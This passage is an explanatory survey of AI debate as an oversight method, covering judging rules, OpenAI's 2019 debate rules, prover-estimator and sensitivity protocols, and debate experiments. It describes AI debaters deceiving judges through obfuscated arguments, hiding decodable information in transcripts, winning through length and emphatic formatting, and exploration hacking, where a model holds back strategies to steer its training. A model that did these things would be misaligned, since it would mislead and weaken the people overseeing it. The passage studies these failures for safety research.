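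The guarantee covers only the strategy studied and does not rule out hidden information in the rest of the transcript. For instance, Alice could reverse her bias at every second step. The biases would cancel out in the judge's average, but a reader who knew the pattern could still decode them.

The check also does not control which true evidence Alice presents, or in what order. Holland and colleagues suggest restricting access to transcripts, shortening debates or making the reported figures less precise, but have not worked out how these measures would affect the verdicts. Keeping the transcript private would not help in the search problem, where the choice among correct answers carries the message.

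## Should the judge reward the likelier answer or the better defended one?

A judge can decide a debate in favour of the answer she thinks is more likely to be true, using any evidence, including who gave the answer. Alternatively, she can decide for the side whose claims stood up to challenge.

The two rules often agree. In the number-adding debate, both favour 54 once the judge has seen that 5 and 8 do not make 14. But suppose the debater for 54 has the right total and carelessly splits it into 22 and 32, when the halves are 23 and 31. Its opponent disputes the 32, and this time the debater for 54 ends up claiming that 5 and 8 make 14. A judge who rewards the better defended answer decides for 55, while one who rewards the likelier answer may still decide for 54 if she has other reasons to trust the debater who gave it.

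### The case against ruling by likelihood

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that ruling for the likelier answer is a poor way to train debaters, even though it seems to be what any honest judge would do. He wanted a judge's instructions to make honesty the best strategy for fully trained debaters, to give useful feedback before debaters reach that point, and to be something a person could follow whether the debaters are good or bad.

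He thought that ruling by likelihood gives poor feedback early in training because nobody's claims are credible yet. A debater who splits a total into two halves only adds two more claims that the judge has no reason to believe, and the judge has no reason to believe the opponent's objections either. Exposing a false claim does not help her much, since a debater with the right answer may also have made one. For example, suppose the judge starts out 60% confident in the first speaker, and untrained debaters make a false supporting claim in 60% of debates when their answer is right and 80% when it is wrong. If the opponent exposes such a claim, the judge's confidence falls only to about 53%. She still rules for the first speaker, who is not penalized for the false claim.

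Demski compared this with school debating. The topics are familiar, so speeches seldom change a judge's mind. A judge who voted for the side she agreed with would therefore seldom reward good arguing.

Late in training, the judge has the opposite problem. When debaters choose their own answers, the first speaker can take the best one, and an opponent who must give a different answer is left with a worse one. A judge who knows this will believe the first speaker and treat the opponent's accusations as probable lies. Even if the opponent proves that the first speaker said something false, she may treat it as a minor mistake that does not affect the answer. The first speaker then has little reason to support its claims or make sure they are true. Demski acknowledged that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he had seen no argument that she would.

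### A debater who refuses to give reasons

Demski considered two other rules. Under one, which he associated with school debating, an unopposed statement counts as true and a refuted statement counts as false, unless someone refutes the refutation. He rejected it quickly because it rewards whoever speaks last. A debater can save a false objection for its final turn, when nobody can answer it.

Under the other rule, the first debater to say something the judge considers false loses, and the opponent's arguments can help her spot the falsehood. If neither debater says anything she considers false, she picks the likelier answer. Demski liked this rule at first because debaters would have to stay honest for longer and longer to win. He changed his mind when he applied the rule to adding up a list of numbers. The judge accepts a claim only if she has evidence for it, so she cannot assume a total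 is right just because nobody refuted it.

He illustrated the problem with an imaginary debate. The first speaker says that the numbers add up to 92 and gives no breakdown. Its opponent says 91, with 50 for the first half and 41 for the second. The first speaker calls this a lie but will not say where the error is. It points out that no rule requires it to give reasons, that the debate is too short for anyone to add up the whole list, and that the judge trusts first speakers. The first speaker wins, and the opponent's explanation has only given the judge more claims that might be false.

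This debate goes wrong because the judge favours the first speaker and because debaters lose nothing by refusing to explain. Rescorla's norm for conversation, that speakers must defend a challenged claim or withdraw it, would remove the second cause. Most people who replied to Demski tried to remove one of these two causes.

### What silence should mean

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, suggested a rule about unchallenged claims. If time remains and nobody challenges a claim, the judge assumes that the debater could have defended it in a debate of the remaining length. If no time remains, she makes her best guess from what the debaters said.

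In the adding example, the judge can settle a dispute about two numbers by adding them. So if one step remains and a total for two numbers goes unchallenged, she can find it credible, because an opponent who thought it false could have used that step to expose it. She can therefore settle a dispute about four numbers in two steps, eight numbers in three, and so on. The debater who explained the 91 would now beat the one who said 92, because it gave a breakdown and its opponent neither gave one nor challenged either half. Christiano accepted that a false breakdown might also win at first, but once opponents learned to challenge false breakdowns, debaters would need true ones.

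He also accepted that the assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He thought the main open research question was how much a judge may infer from that silence.

Demski asked how this rule related to ruling by likelihood. Christiano answered that if debate works, fully trained debaters win with the better answer, so a judge who believes debate works will also think the winning answer is more likely to be true. The two rules then give the same verdicts. But this agreement results from successful training, so it cannot explain why training succeeds.

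Demski still worried about circular arguments too long for the debate to expose. Christiano replied that a judge who runs out of steps should accept only what is evident to her and stay unsure of the rest. Her doubt about the last claim then carries over to every claim that depends on it, so a debater gains little from a circular argument.

### Hiding or removing the first speaker's advantage

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended having the judge reward the likelier answer. She thought developers could make up for poor early feedback by first training the system on debates between people, or by letting it observe people until it could predict a judge's opinion. She also assumed that one debater would be assigned to argue for yes and the other for no, so the judge would learn nothing from who spoke first.

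Demski agreed that assigning positions greatly reduced his concern. But a debater assigned the wrong side has to argue for a falsehood, so honesty can no longer be the best strategy for both debaters. Demski also passed on Misha Yagudin's point that the best answer to an apparently yes-or-no question is often "it depends" or "both are wrong".

Another remedy is to let the debaters choose their answers in turn but hide the order from the judge. Demski suggested this himself and saw how it might fail. A debater could argue that its rival's answer seems chosen to be close to its own, and the judge would be right to treat this as evidence. Kosoy proposed having two AI systems give answers and two others argue about them without knowing which answer had the favoured role.

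Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested having both debaters answer at the same time and drawing new answers whenever they agreed. Demski pointed out that copies of one model may agree long before their answers are any good, which would leave nothing to learn from. Shah expected that developers could solve this by rewarding varied answers early in training and gradually withdrawing the reward.

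These changes remove one reason for the judge to defer to a debater, but they do not force the debater to explain itself. A judge who rules by likelihood may still trust it for other reasons, such as a confident style. Kosoy noted that even when the debaters are in equal positions, a judge who has grown used to good answers may stop scrutinising the arguments.

### OpenAI's 2019 rules

Christiano referred Demski to rules he had helped develop on OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how the team arrived at these rules by staging debates between people about physics puzzles. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

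Free-form debates did not come close to this. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to regain control of the discussion. The team therefore replaced free discussion with a fixed procedure:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both present a short argument at the same time, made up of two to four supporting claims.
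2. Each debater may then object to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. If any objections are challenged and the limit on rounds allows, one of them becomes the subject of a new round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debaters reach the limit, the judge decides the last round. This step is called arbitration.

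In an example from Barnes and her co-authors, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one objects that there are eight. They next dispute whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and finally whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge just has to see that 7 is the only prime in that last range, and the debater who said nine loses.

The rules also let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which cannot adjust its answers to suit later turns. In the prime-counting example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy answers that it means more than 5 and up to 10. That range contains only one prime, 7. Including 5 would make it two, but the range would then overlap with the other part of the count. The dishonest debater therefore has to choose which of these errors to defend.

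The team used cross-examination to address ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, a debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and water would spill out of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this does not make the water spill. Water would spill if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but it stays the same. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step its opponent attacked. An early answer about whether "the iceberg" included the air would have shown the opponent which step to attack.

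At arbitration, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. If the debate ended early because the debaters conceded every objection, she assumes that she would probably have accepted each one after a debate. She also assumes that no other claim has an obvious flaw she would have recognised. Throughout, she treats at least one debater as perfectly honest.

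The rules therefore combine the two ways of judging:

| Part of the rules | How it decides |
|---|---|
| One disputed objection settles the whole debate. | By defence. The judge's opinion of the original answer does not count. |
| A debater loses if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled. | By defence. It loses even if its answer is probably right. |
| Claims that both debaters accept count as true. | By defence. They stand because nobody challenged them. |
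| Conceded objections count as probably valid. | By both. The judge estimates how a debate about them would have ended. |
| In the last round, the judge picks the more accurate and helpful position. | By likelihood, but on a question small enough for her to assess. |

Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that the instruction about conceded objections was wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and raises a false objection that would succeed 15% of the time. The honest debater would win 85% of the time by challenging the objection. If it would win 88% of the time by conceding, it should concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection.

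They also doubted whether the assumption of a perfectly honest debater would suit training. Training based on it rewards complete honesty over dishonesty but may not reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest, which is Demski's early-training problem. A commenter replied that the debater that lies more should still lose more often, because its opponent will usually catch it first. Suppose two debaters alternate turns until one is caught lying, and the first tells a detectable lie in 10% of its turns and the second in 20%. The second then loses about 64% of the time. The commenter added that this depends on how judges treat lies about irrelevant points, since debaters may learn to search for trivial errors if judges punish every one.

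Christiano told Demski that the team was already revising the rules. After settling the disputed objection, the debaters would return to the original question and could make new arguments, but a debater who had made an untenable claim would still face a penalty. A debater with the right answer could then recover from a careless split.

### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

Theories of debate usually show that a debater with the right answer has a winning strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training will not necessarily find that strategy. In their model, a Proposer answers a series of yes-or-no questions and defends each answer against a Responder. The debaters see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers, and they do not know in advance which arguments will convince the judge. A mistake is a wrong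 answer from the Proposer, regardless of the judge's verdict.

The judge in this model rules on how well the Proposer defends an answer. The true answer is the one that the Proposer can defend against every possible reply, but the judge may still rule against it if the Proposer defends it badly. That verdict does not count as an error by the judge.

In one of their examples, every round uses the same question. The Proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If it uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the Responder says. If it uses the other, she gives whichever answer the Responder names. The Proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps any combination that wins, and drops any that loses.

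Now suppose the Responder always names the Proposer's own answer. One time in four, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. It wins, so it never changes and keeps giving the wrong answer. If the Responder always names the opposite answer, every combination of answer and argument except the right one loses, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Lechner and her co-authors trace the difference to how one measures the Responder's success. Even the best Responder loses every round against a Proposer with the right answer and the decisive argument. If we judge Responders by how many rounds they lose in the worst case, they all do equally badly, including the one that always agrees. The paper therefore counts only the Responder's *regret*, which is its number of losses minus the number of rounds that no reply could have won. The Proposer can always win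 if it knows the judge, so its regret is simply its number of losses. This gives a bound:

mistakes ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret

One debater loses each round, and if the Proposer is wrong, some reply could have won the round. So whenever the Proposer makes a mistake, the debater who lost could have avoided losing.

The example is less worrying for practical training than it looks. A Responder trained to win would probably learn not to always agree, because it would gain by naming the opposite answer whenever the Proposer used the weak argument. But the example still shows that a debater can keep winning with a wrong answer if its opponent has no reason to look for a successful challenge.

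Another theorem compares opposed debaters with cooperative ones, who share the aim of minimising mistakes. In its example, cooperative debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds. Some questions have an obvious answer but an argument that the Proposer can only guess, so it cannot avoid losing half of those rounds. Guessing at random on the one question with an unknown answer therefore leaves its worst-case record unchanged. The Proposer could instead learn that answer after one round, and its objective would not prevent it from doing so. The theorem shows only that the objective permits failure, not that opposed debaters must fail. Cooperative debaters also already aim to give true answers, which is the aim that training is meant to produce.

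Lechner and colleagues also show that real errors by the judge can lead the learner to make many more mistakes. When a learner is given the answers directly and a few are wrong, some methods bring its error rate down towards the share of wrong answers. In debate, the error rate may stay well above the share of wrong verdicts. For some problems where a perfect judge would lead to *d* mistakes, *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*, even with cooperative debaters. A judge who rules by defence can therefore safely reject a badly defended truth, but needs to be right about which side defended its claims.

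### Training against the judge's opinion

Ruling by likelihood has a further problem if debaters become very good at changing the judge's mind. In a comment on Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a system trained to produce highly rated sentences will look for cases where the ratings don't match the truth. His example was an early search engine that ranked recipes by how often a page used the word "omelet", which worked until spammers filled their pages with the word.

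In his example, an answer's rating is its quality plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and the variance of the errors is ten times that of quality. On average, an answer rated 11 will then have a quality of 1, which is still above the mean, and the other 10 points will be error. Ngo agreed with the argument and hoped that debate would let people evaluate more complex arguments before it stopped working. Another commenter, William_S, suggested having people judge single steps without seeing the rest, as they could with a mathematical proof, because the steps need not become harder as the conclusions do.

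Google DeepMind tested training with a judge that ruled by likelihood, deciding whether Alice's final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each debate, then rewarded Alice with the share of votes she won and Bob with the rest. On new problems, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob as critic and 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training without him and training on the true answers.

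Ruling by likelihood can therefore train better answers, at least in mathematics that the judge partly understands. The judge model could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Its weights were also fixed, so it could not come to trust Alice as she improved. Such growing trust causes the late-training problem that Demski described, and people who judged thousands of debates might well develop it.

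The experiment also showed how a critic can win without a good objection. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of Bob's critiques, he wrote longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but risked cutting off useful explanations. Even with the limits, Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post, Bob used bold type and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They suggest adding rules to the judge's prompt might help. A judge who rewarded the better defended answer would need such rules too, or she might mistake an emphatic objection for a successful one.

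### Can a less accurate judge train more accurate debaters?

Neither the OpenAI team nor Kenton and colleagues compared the two judging rules in training, but a calculation shows how judging the defence could work better. Suppose first speakers are right in 90% of debates. They successfully defend right answers 70% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. One judge rules for the first speaker only if the defence succeeds. The other sees the same debates and rules for whichever answer is more likely to be true.

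When a defence fails, the judge who rules by likelihood lowers her confidence in the first speaker from 90% to about 82%. That is still well over half, so she rules for the first speaker every time.

| | Ruling by likelihood | Ruling by defence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 90% | 69% |
| First speaker wins with a right answer | 100% | 70% |
| First speaker wins with a wrong answer | 100% | 40% |

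A judge who rewards the likelier answer makes the best use of the evidence in each debate. But like a court that fines everyone in a stadium crowd, this judge gives first speakers no reason to be right. A judge who rewards the better defended answer is wrong in nearly a third of debates, but a first speaker is 30 percentage points more likely to win with a right answer than with a wrong one. If training with this judge makes first speakers right 99% of the time, someone who uses their answers without a debate will do better than the 90% she could get before.

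Using the judge's probabilities as rewards would recover some of the lost incentive. If the judge who rules by likelihood set each first speaker's reward to her probability that the answer was right, a right answer would receive about 0.90 on average and a wrong one about 0.87. A model could learn from this difference in training, but it is only about an eighth as large as the difference under ruling by defence, and noise or bias in the judge's estimates could easily hide it.

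So a rule that sometimes rejects the likelier answer can produce more correct answers after training. Some evidence suggests that training can work despite bad verdicts. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate even as critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

The benefit depends on right answers being easier to defend than wrong ones. If debaters could also defend wrong answers 70% of the time, for instance with arguments too large to refute, the judge who rules by defence would still reject many right answers, and her verdicts would no longer give debaters a reason to prefer right answers. The rule may also teach a debater to choose an answer it can defend in the time allowed over a better one that it can't.

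## When does surviving challenge fail to show that an answer is true?

Surviving challenge is evidence for an answer only if true answers survive more often than false ones. This condition can fail when nobody can find the flaw in the argument for a false answer, or when nobody can turn the reasons for a true answer into an argument the judge can follow. The main remedy for hidden flaws also makes some true answers harder to defend.

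### Flaws that nobody can find

The rules that OpenAI's team wrote in 2019 rely on an honest debater to point out the flaw in a bad argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can locate the flaw, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

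One of their examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no factors picks a number X and says that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof that the test works contains a mistake, without saying where.

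Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find the factors. They were more worried about arguments that offer no such clue, and used formal logic to show how a debater can hide one false step among any number of true ones. Suppose the debater wants to defend a false claim, F. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false.

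1. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, but nobody can say which.
2. To support A, it picks another unsettled statement, B. It claims "if B, then A", and also claims that if this conditional is true, so is A. If A is false, exactly one of the new claims is false. If A is true, both are true.
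3. It splits "if A, then F" in the same way, using a statement C. There are now four claims, and exactly one is false.
4. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

Suppose an argument contains 1,024 claims, one of them false, and the judge checks 100 at random. Even if she can settle any claim she checks, she will miss the false one about 90% of the time. An honest argument of the same size would always pass. So if she started out 50% confident that the argument was honest, seeing it pass all 100 checks should raise her confidence only to about 53%.

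The same method works in ordinary language. The debater looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

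Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Barnes and Christiano drew some of them as trees of claims, which already had around 30 claims when less than half filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest debater at the end of a branch, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the honest debater might have only a feeling, from solving many physics problems, that the opponent's approach makes the problem messy. Another commenter suggested having both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance. This works only for arguments short enough to write out.

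Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust two kinds of argument. The first kind is small enough that a search would find even a single flaw. The second is robust, meaning that if the conclusion is false, many of the steps are false too, and a few random checks would probably find one of them.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of robustness into a protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob only estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw in it. Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong.

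1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for combining their answers into an answer to the whole.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains when she named the right direction and loses when she named the wrong one.
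5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a person settles the remaining subclaim. Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow with each round, so if Bob lies early and Alice exposes him late, he loses more than he gained from the lie.

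Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into eight ranges and claims that each range is empty, but one of them contains a factor. Bob has run the fast test, so he gives "prime" a probability of 0. He says that exactly one of the eight claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 7/8 chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in step 4.

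If she then picks a range at random and says that 7/8 is too low, she gains 1/8 seven times out of eight and loses 7/8 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She could do better only by knowing where the factor is, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that with limited extra work, Bob can match whatever she knows.

### The stability condition

An honest Alice has to be able to beat a lying Bob. Suppose the number is prime, and Alice's argument divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob can still give "prime" a probability of 0 while giving each of these claims a 1,023/1,024 chance of being true, which is almost right. Alice can show that he is wrong about any range she chooses, but she gains only 1/1,024 by doing so.

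The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. When all 1,024 subclaims must hold, ρ is 1,024.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 66 of 99 did. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If Bob insists that the claim is false, he has to give at least one of the 66 about a 1/4 chance of being wrong. If Alice picks that study and it holds up, she gains about 1/4.

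The designers set the rewards for a chosen value of ρ. If they choose ρ = 4, then in a debate that splits the claim only once, Bob avoids losing 1/16 by lying about the answer at the start. He would lose about 1/4 by lying about the drug, so he should tell the truth there, but he would lose only 1/1,024 by lying about the prime number, so he should lie about that.

An honest Alice can therefore expect to lose whenever her only argument is unstable, even if both debaters know that her answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. An honest Bob can still defeat the false ones, but protecting the judge from obfuscated arguments in this way means also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since a single bad step can invalidate one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues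 suggest that debaters might give computer-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and reserve the protocol for conclusions drawn from many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee is also limited in practice. The limit on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3n), where n is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 17 million for eight subclaims, and for 99 studies it is far beyond what any computer could handle. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method for constructing the strategy requires the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

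### What changed in 2026

The main theorem in the original version of the paper contained an error because the paper defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and later joined as authors. The version dated July 2026 uses the definition above, which concerns each subclaim's overall probability.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge has to read very little when Bob names a wrong step in Alice's computation, as in the simplest version of doubly efficient debate. If the computation has about a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. But the paper assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always knows where the error is. An obfuscated argument defeats debate because Bob cannot name the wrong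 step, even if the judge could easily check it once he did.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops the probability estimates. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers, using the same quantity ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a single claim the judge can settle.

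Bob does not need to know which of Alice's answers are false. If she says that two-thirds of the published papers on a question support her claim, and most in fact do not, then at least a quarter of the papers she cites do not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one at random. If she cites only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. In that case, he can win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

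When claims are split over k levels, Bob's chance of exposing a false answer is at least 1 in ρ^k. With ρ at 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so 293 debates would catch a false answer 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean settling nearly a million claims.

These figures assume that the judge is never wrong about the final claim. If she is wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of getting through 293 debates without a loss. The judge would instead have to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of about 2.5%, which would take more debates.

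In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. The earlier protocol guaranteed only that Alice would not gain from dishonesty on average, against a Bob trained to respond to her in particular. However, the new protocol covers exactly the same kinds of argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking for answers. In the example with three levels, a judge who wants to be right at least 90% of the time must settle at least 52 claims, even with an honest Bob helping. The same result implies that the judge must check most of the steps in an argument where every step has to hold.

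Alice can now lose because the judge finds that one of her claims is false or because Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive. In the second case, the judge has learned something about her argument but almost nothing about whether her answer is true.

### True answers without arguments

Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many answers that they could not support to the same degree with an argument a layperson could check. They distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning step by step from knowledge gained by learning patterns in many examples. Debate is suited to step-by-step reasoning. A doctor who recognises a rare disease at a glance may be relying on her experience with thousands of patients, and she cannot take a judge through all of those cases.

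*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes using debate for work that seems to depend on knowledge people can't always put into words. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, is for a hypothetical AI company that uses a model for its own research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and to help choose research directions. An experienced researcher may rightly expect one experiment to work and another to fail without being able to say why. If a judge relied only on arguments, a model with judgement as good as that researcher's could lose to one that argued more persuasively for the wrong experiment.

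Sometimes a debater can show that an answer is true without explaining it. OpenAI's 2019 team dropped a question about a slinky, a loose coiled spring sold as a toy, because nobody could explain its behavior. No honest debater could have won by explaining the physics. But a judge with a slinky could have repeated the experiment, much as Bronner could take out his broken watch, and verified the answer without understanding why it was true.

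Questions of research judgement can seldom be tested so quickly, since the judge may want to avoid the expense of running the experiment. She then has to decide what to do about an answer that may well be true but nobody can defend.

### Rule against it, abstain or trust the record?

In a debate between two answers, ruling against one means endorsing the other, so a judge who rules against every answer that its debater fails to defend will often endorse a false one. A failed defence may also be very weak evidence that an answer is false. Suppose that, on questions of this kind, debaters can defend 20% of true answers and 5% of false ones. If the judge starts out 50% confident in an answer, a successful defence should raise her confidence to 80%, but a failed one should lower it only to about 46%.

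Someone deciding what to believe should therefore abstain in such a case, or stay close to her earlier opinion. The protocol in the safety case sketch is likewise supposed to return no answer when no stable argument is available. This avoids false outputs but makes the protocol less useful if it often returns no answer.

Letting the judge abstain can reward obfuscation in training. If a win earns 1, a loss 0 and an abstention ½, a debater with a false answer earns more by obfuscating until the judge abstains than by arguing clearly and losing. To remove this incentive, the judge has to give an undefended answer less than ½, even though she cannot tell whether it is false. Debaters with true answers they cannot defend will then also be penalized, and may learn to give safer and less useful answers. A developer could reduce this problem by leaving questions with such answers out of debate training,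 as OpenAI's team did with the slinky.

Third, the judge could count the model's record of predicting experiments as a reason to accept its answer. She would still be deferring to the model, but on grounds she can check. If the model was right about 90 of 100 comparable experiments, its underlying accuracy is probably between about 83% and 94%. The opponent can also challenge the record, for example by showing that the earlier experiments were easier to predict or that somebody left out the failures.

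Someone deciding which experiment to run should give a model's good record of past predictions more weight than a fluent explanation she cannot check. But that record should not decide the reward in training, because a model that wins on its record gains nothing by being right this time. At least for experiments that someone eventually runs, the developer can avoid this by waiting for the result and basing the reward on whether the prediction was right.

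The developer also has to choose carefully how to score predictions. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim with a 98% chance of being true. If the judge picks whichever debater gave the prediction closer to the outcome, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will beat one who honestly says 98%. They instead used a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the honest figure scores better on average.

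### What a successful defence requires

Debate can favour a wrong answer even if the debaters know everything and the judge reasons correctly from what they show her. Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this with a simple model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is exactly right whenever both debaters play as well as possible.

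In Kovařík and Carey's model, the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is a quantity that depends on some of them. The debaters give their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing N features each. The judge updates her estimate correctly after each one. The debater whose answer is closer to her final estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about single features, because the opponent could point them out and the judge could check.

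Such a debate is provably truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help. In a shorter debate, a badly wrong answer can win. Suppose the question is whether four tossed coins show an even number of heads, and each debater has three turns. The honest debater correctly says yes and reveals three of the coins. The opponent answers "50%" and spends its turns on irrelevant facts. With one coin still hidden, the judge's estimate is exactly 50%, so the opponent wins.

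The judge in this model considers what the debaters reveal but not what they avoid. A real judge might wonder why the opponent never mentioned the last coin. Christiano wanted judges to draw this kind of inference from silence, but it helps only if the judge knows that the opponent could have revealed the coin.

A successful defence is evidence that an answer is true only if three conditions hold. The debate must be long enough to bring out the facts that could change the verdict. If the answer is false, the argument for it must contain either a flaw that the opponent can find or so many flaws that random checks will probably hit one. The judge must also recognise a flaw when she reaches it.

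Surviving challenge also fails to show that an answer is true if the opponent is not trying to win. The safety case sketch warns of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use certain good objections because he does not want people to know about them. False answers would then survive even though he could have objected to them. One proposed way to test whether Alice is exploration hacking is to freeze her and continue training Bob. If her reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back.

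Even if all of this holds, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* claims only that the model will be wrong in at most a small share of cases. It therefore proposes using the model only for work in which a few wrong answers can do little damage, and continuing to train it during use so that the share does not grow.

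## What have experiments measured, correct verdicts or checked ones?

Researchers can test whether a judge recognises a flaw when a debate reaches it, but most experiments measure how often the judge's verdict matches an answer key. A judge can match the key without recognising the flaw, by guessing, deferring to a debater or already knowing the answer. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by choosing questions and comparisons carefully. A few recent experiments also examined what the judge did.

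### Hidden passages and visible questions

The early experiments used questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer these questions more accurately. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between language models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text.

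Hiding the story makes it unlikely that the judge already knew the answer. In the consultancy baseline, the consultant is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores only 50%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that Khan and colleagues' judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

But a debater who quotes the crucial passage gives the judge evidence she lacked, and that may not help her check reasoning she cannot follow. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this harder case on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, using weak AI judges that could see the whole question. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

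### Catching errors in code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer alone. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids. The researchers could use test cases and answer keys to determine whether each verdict was correct.

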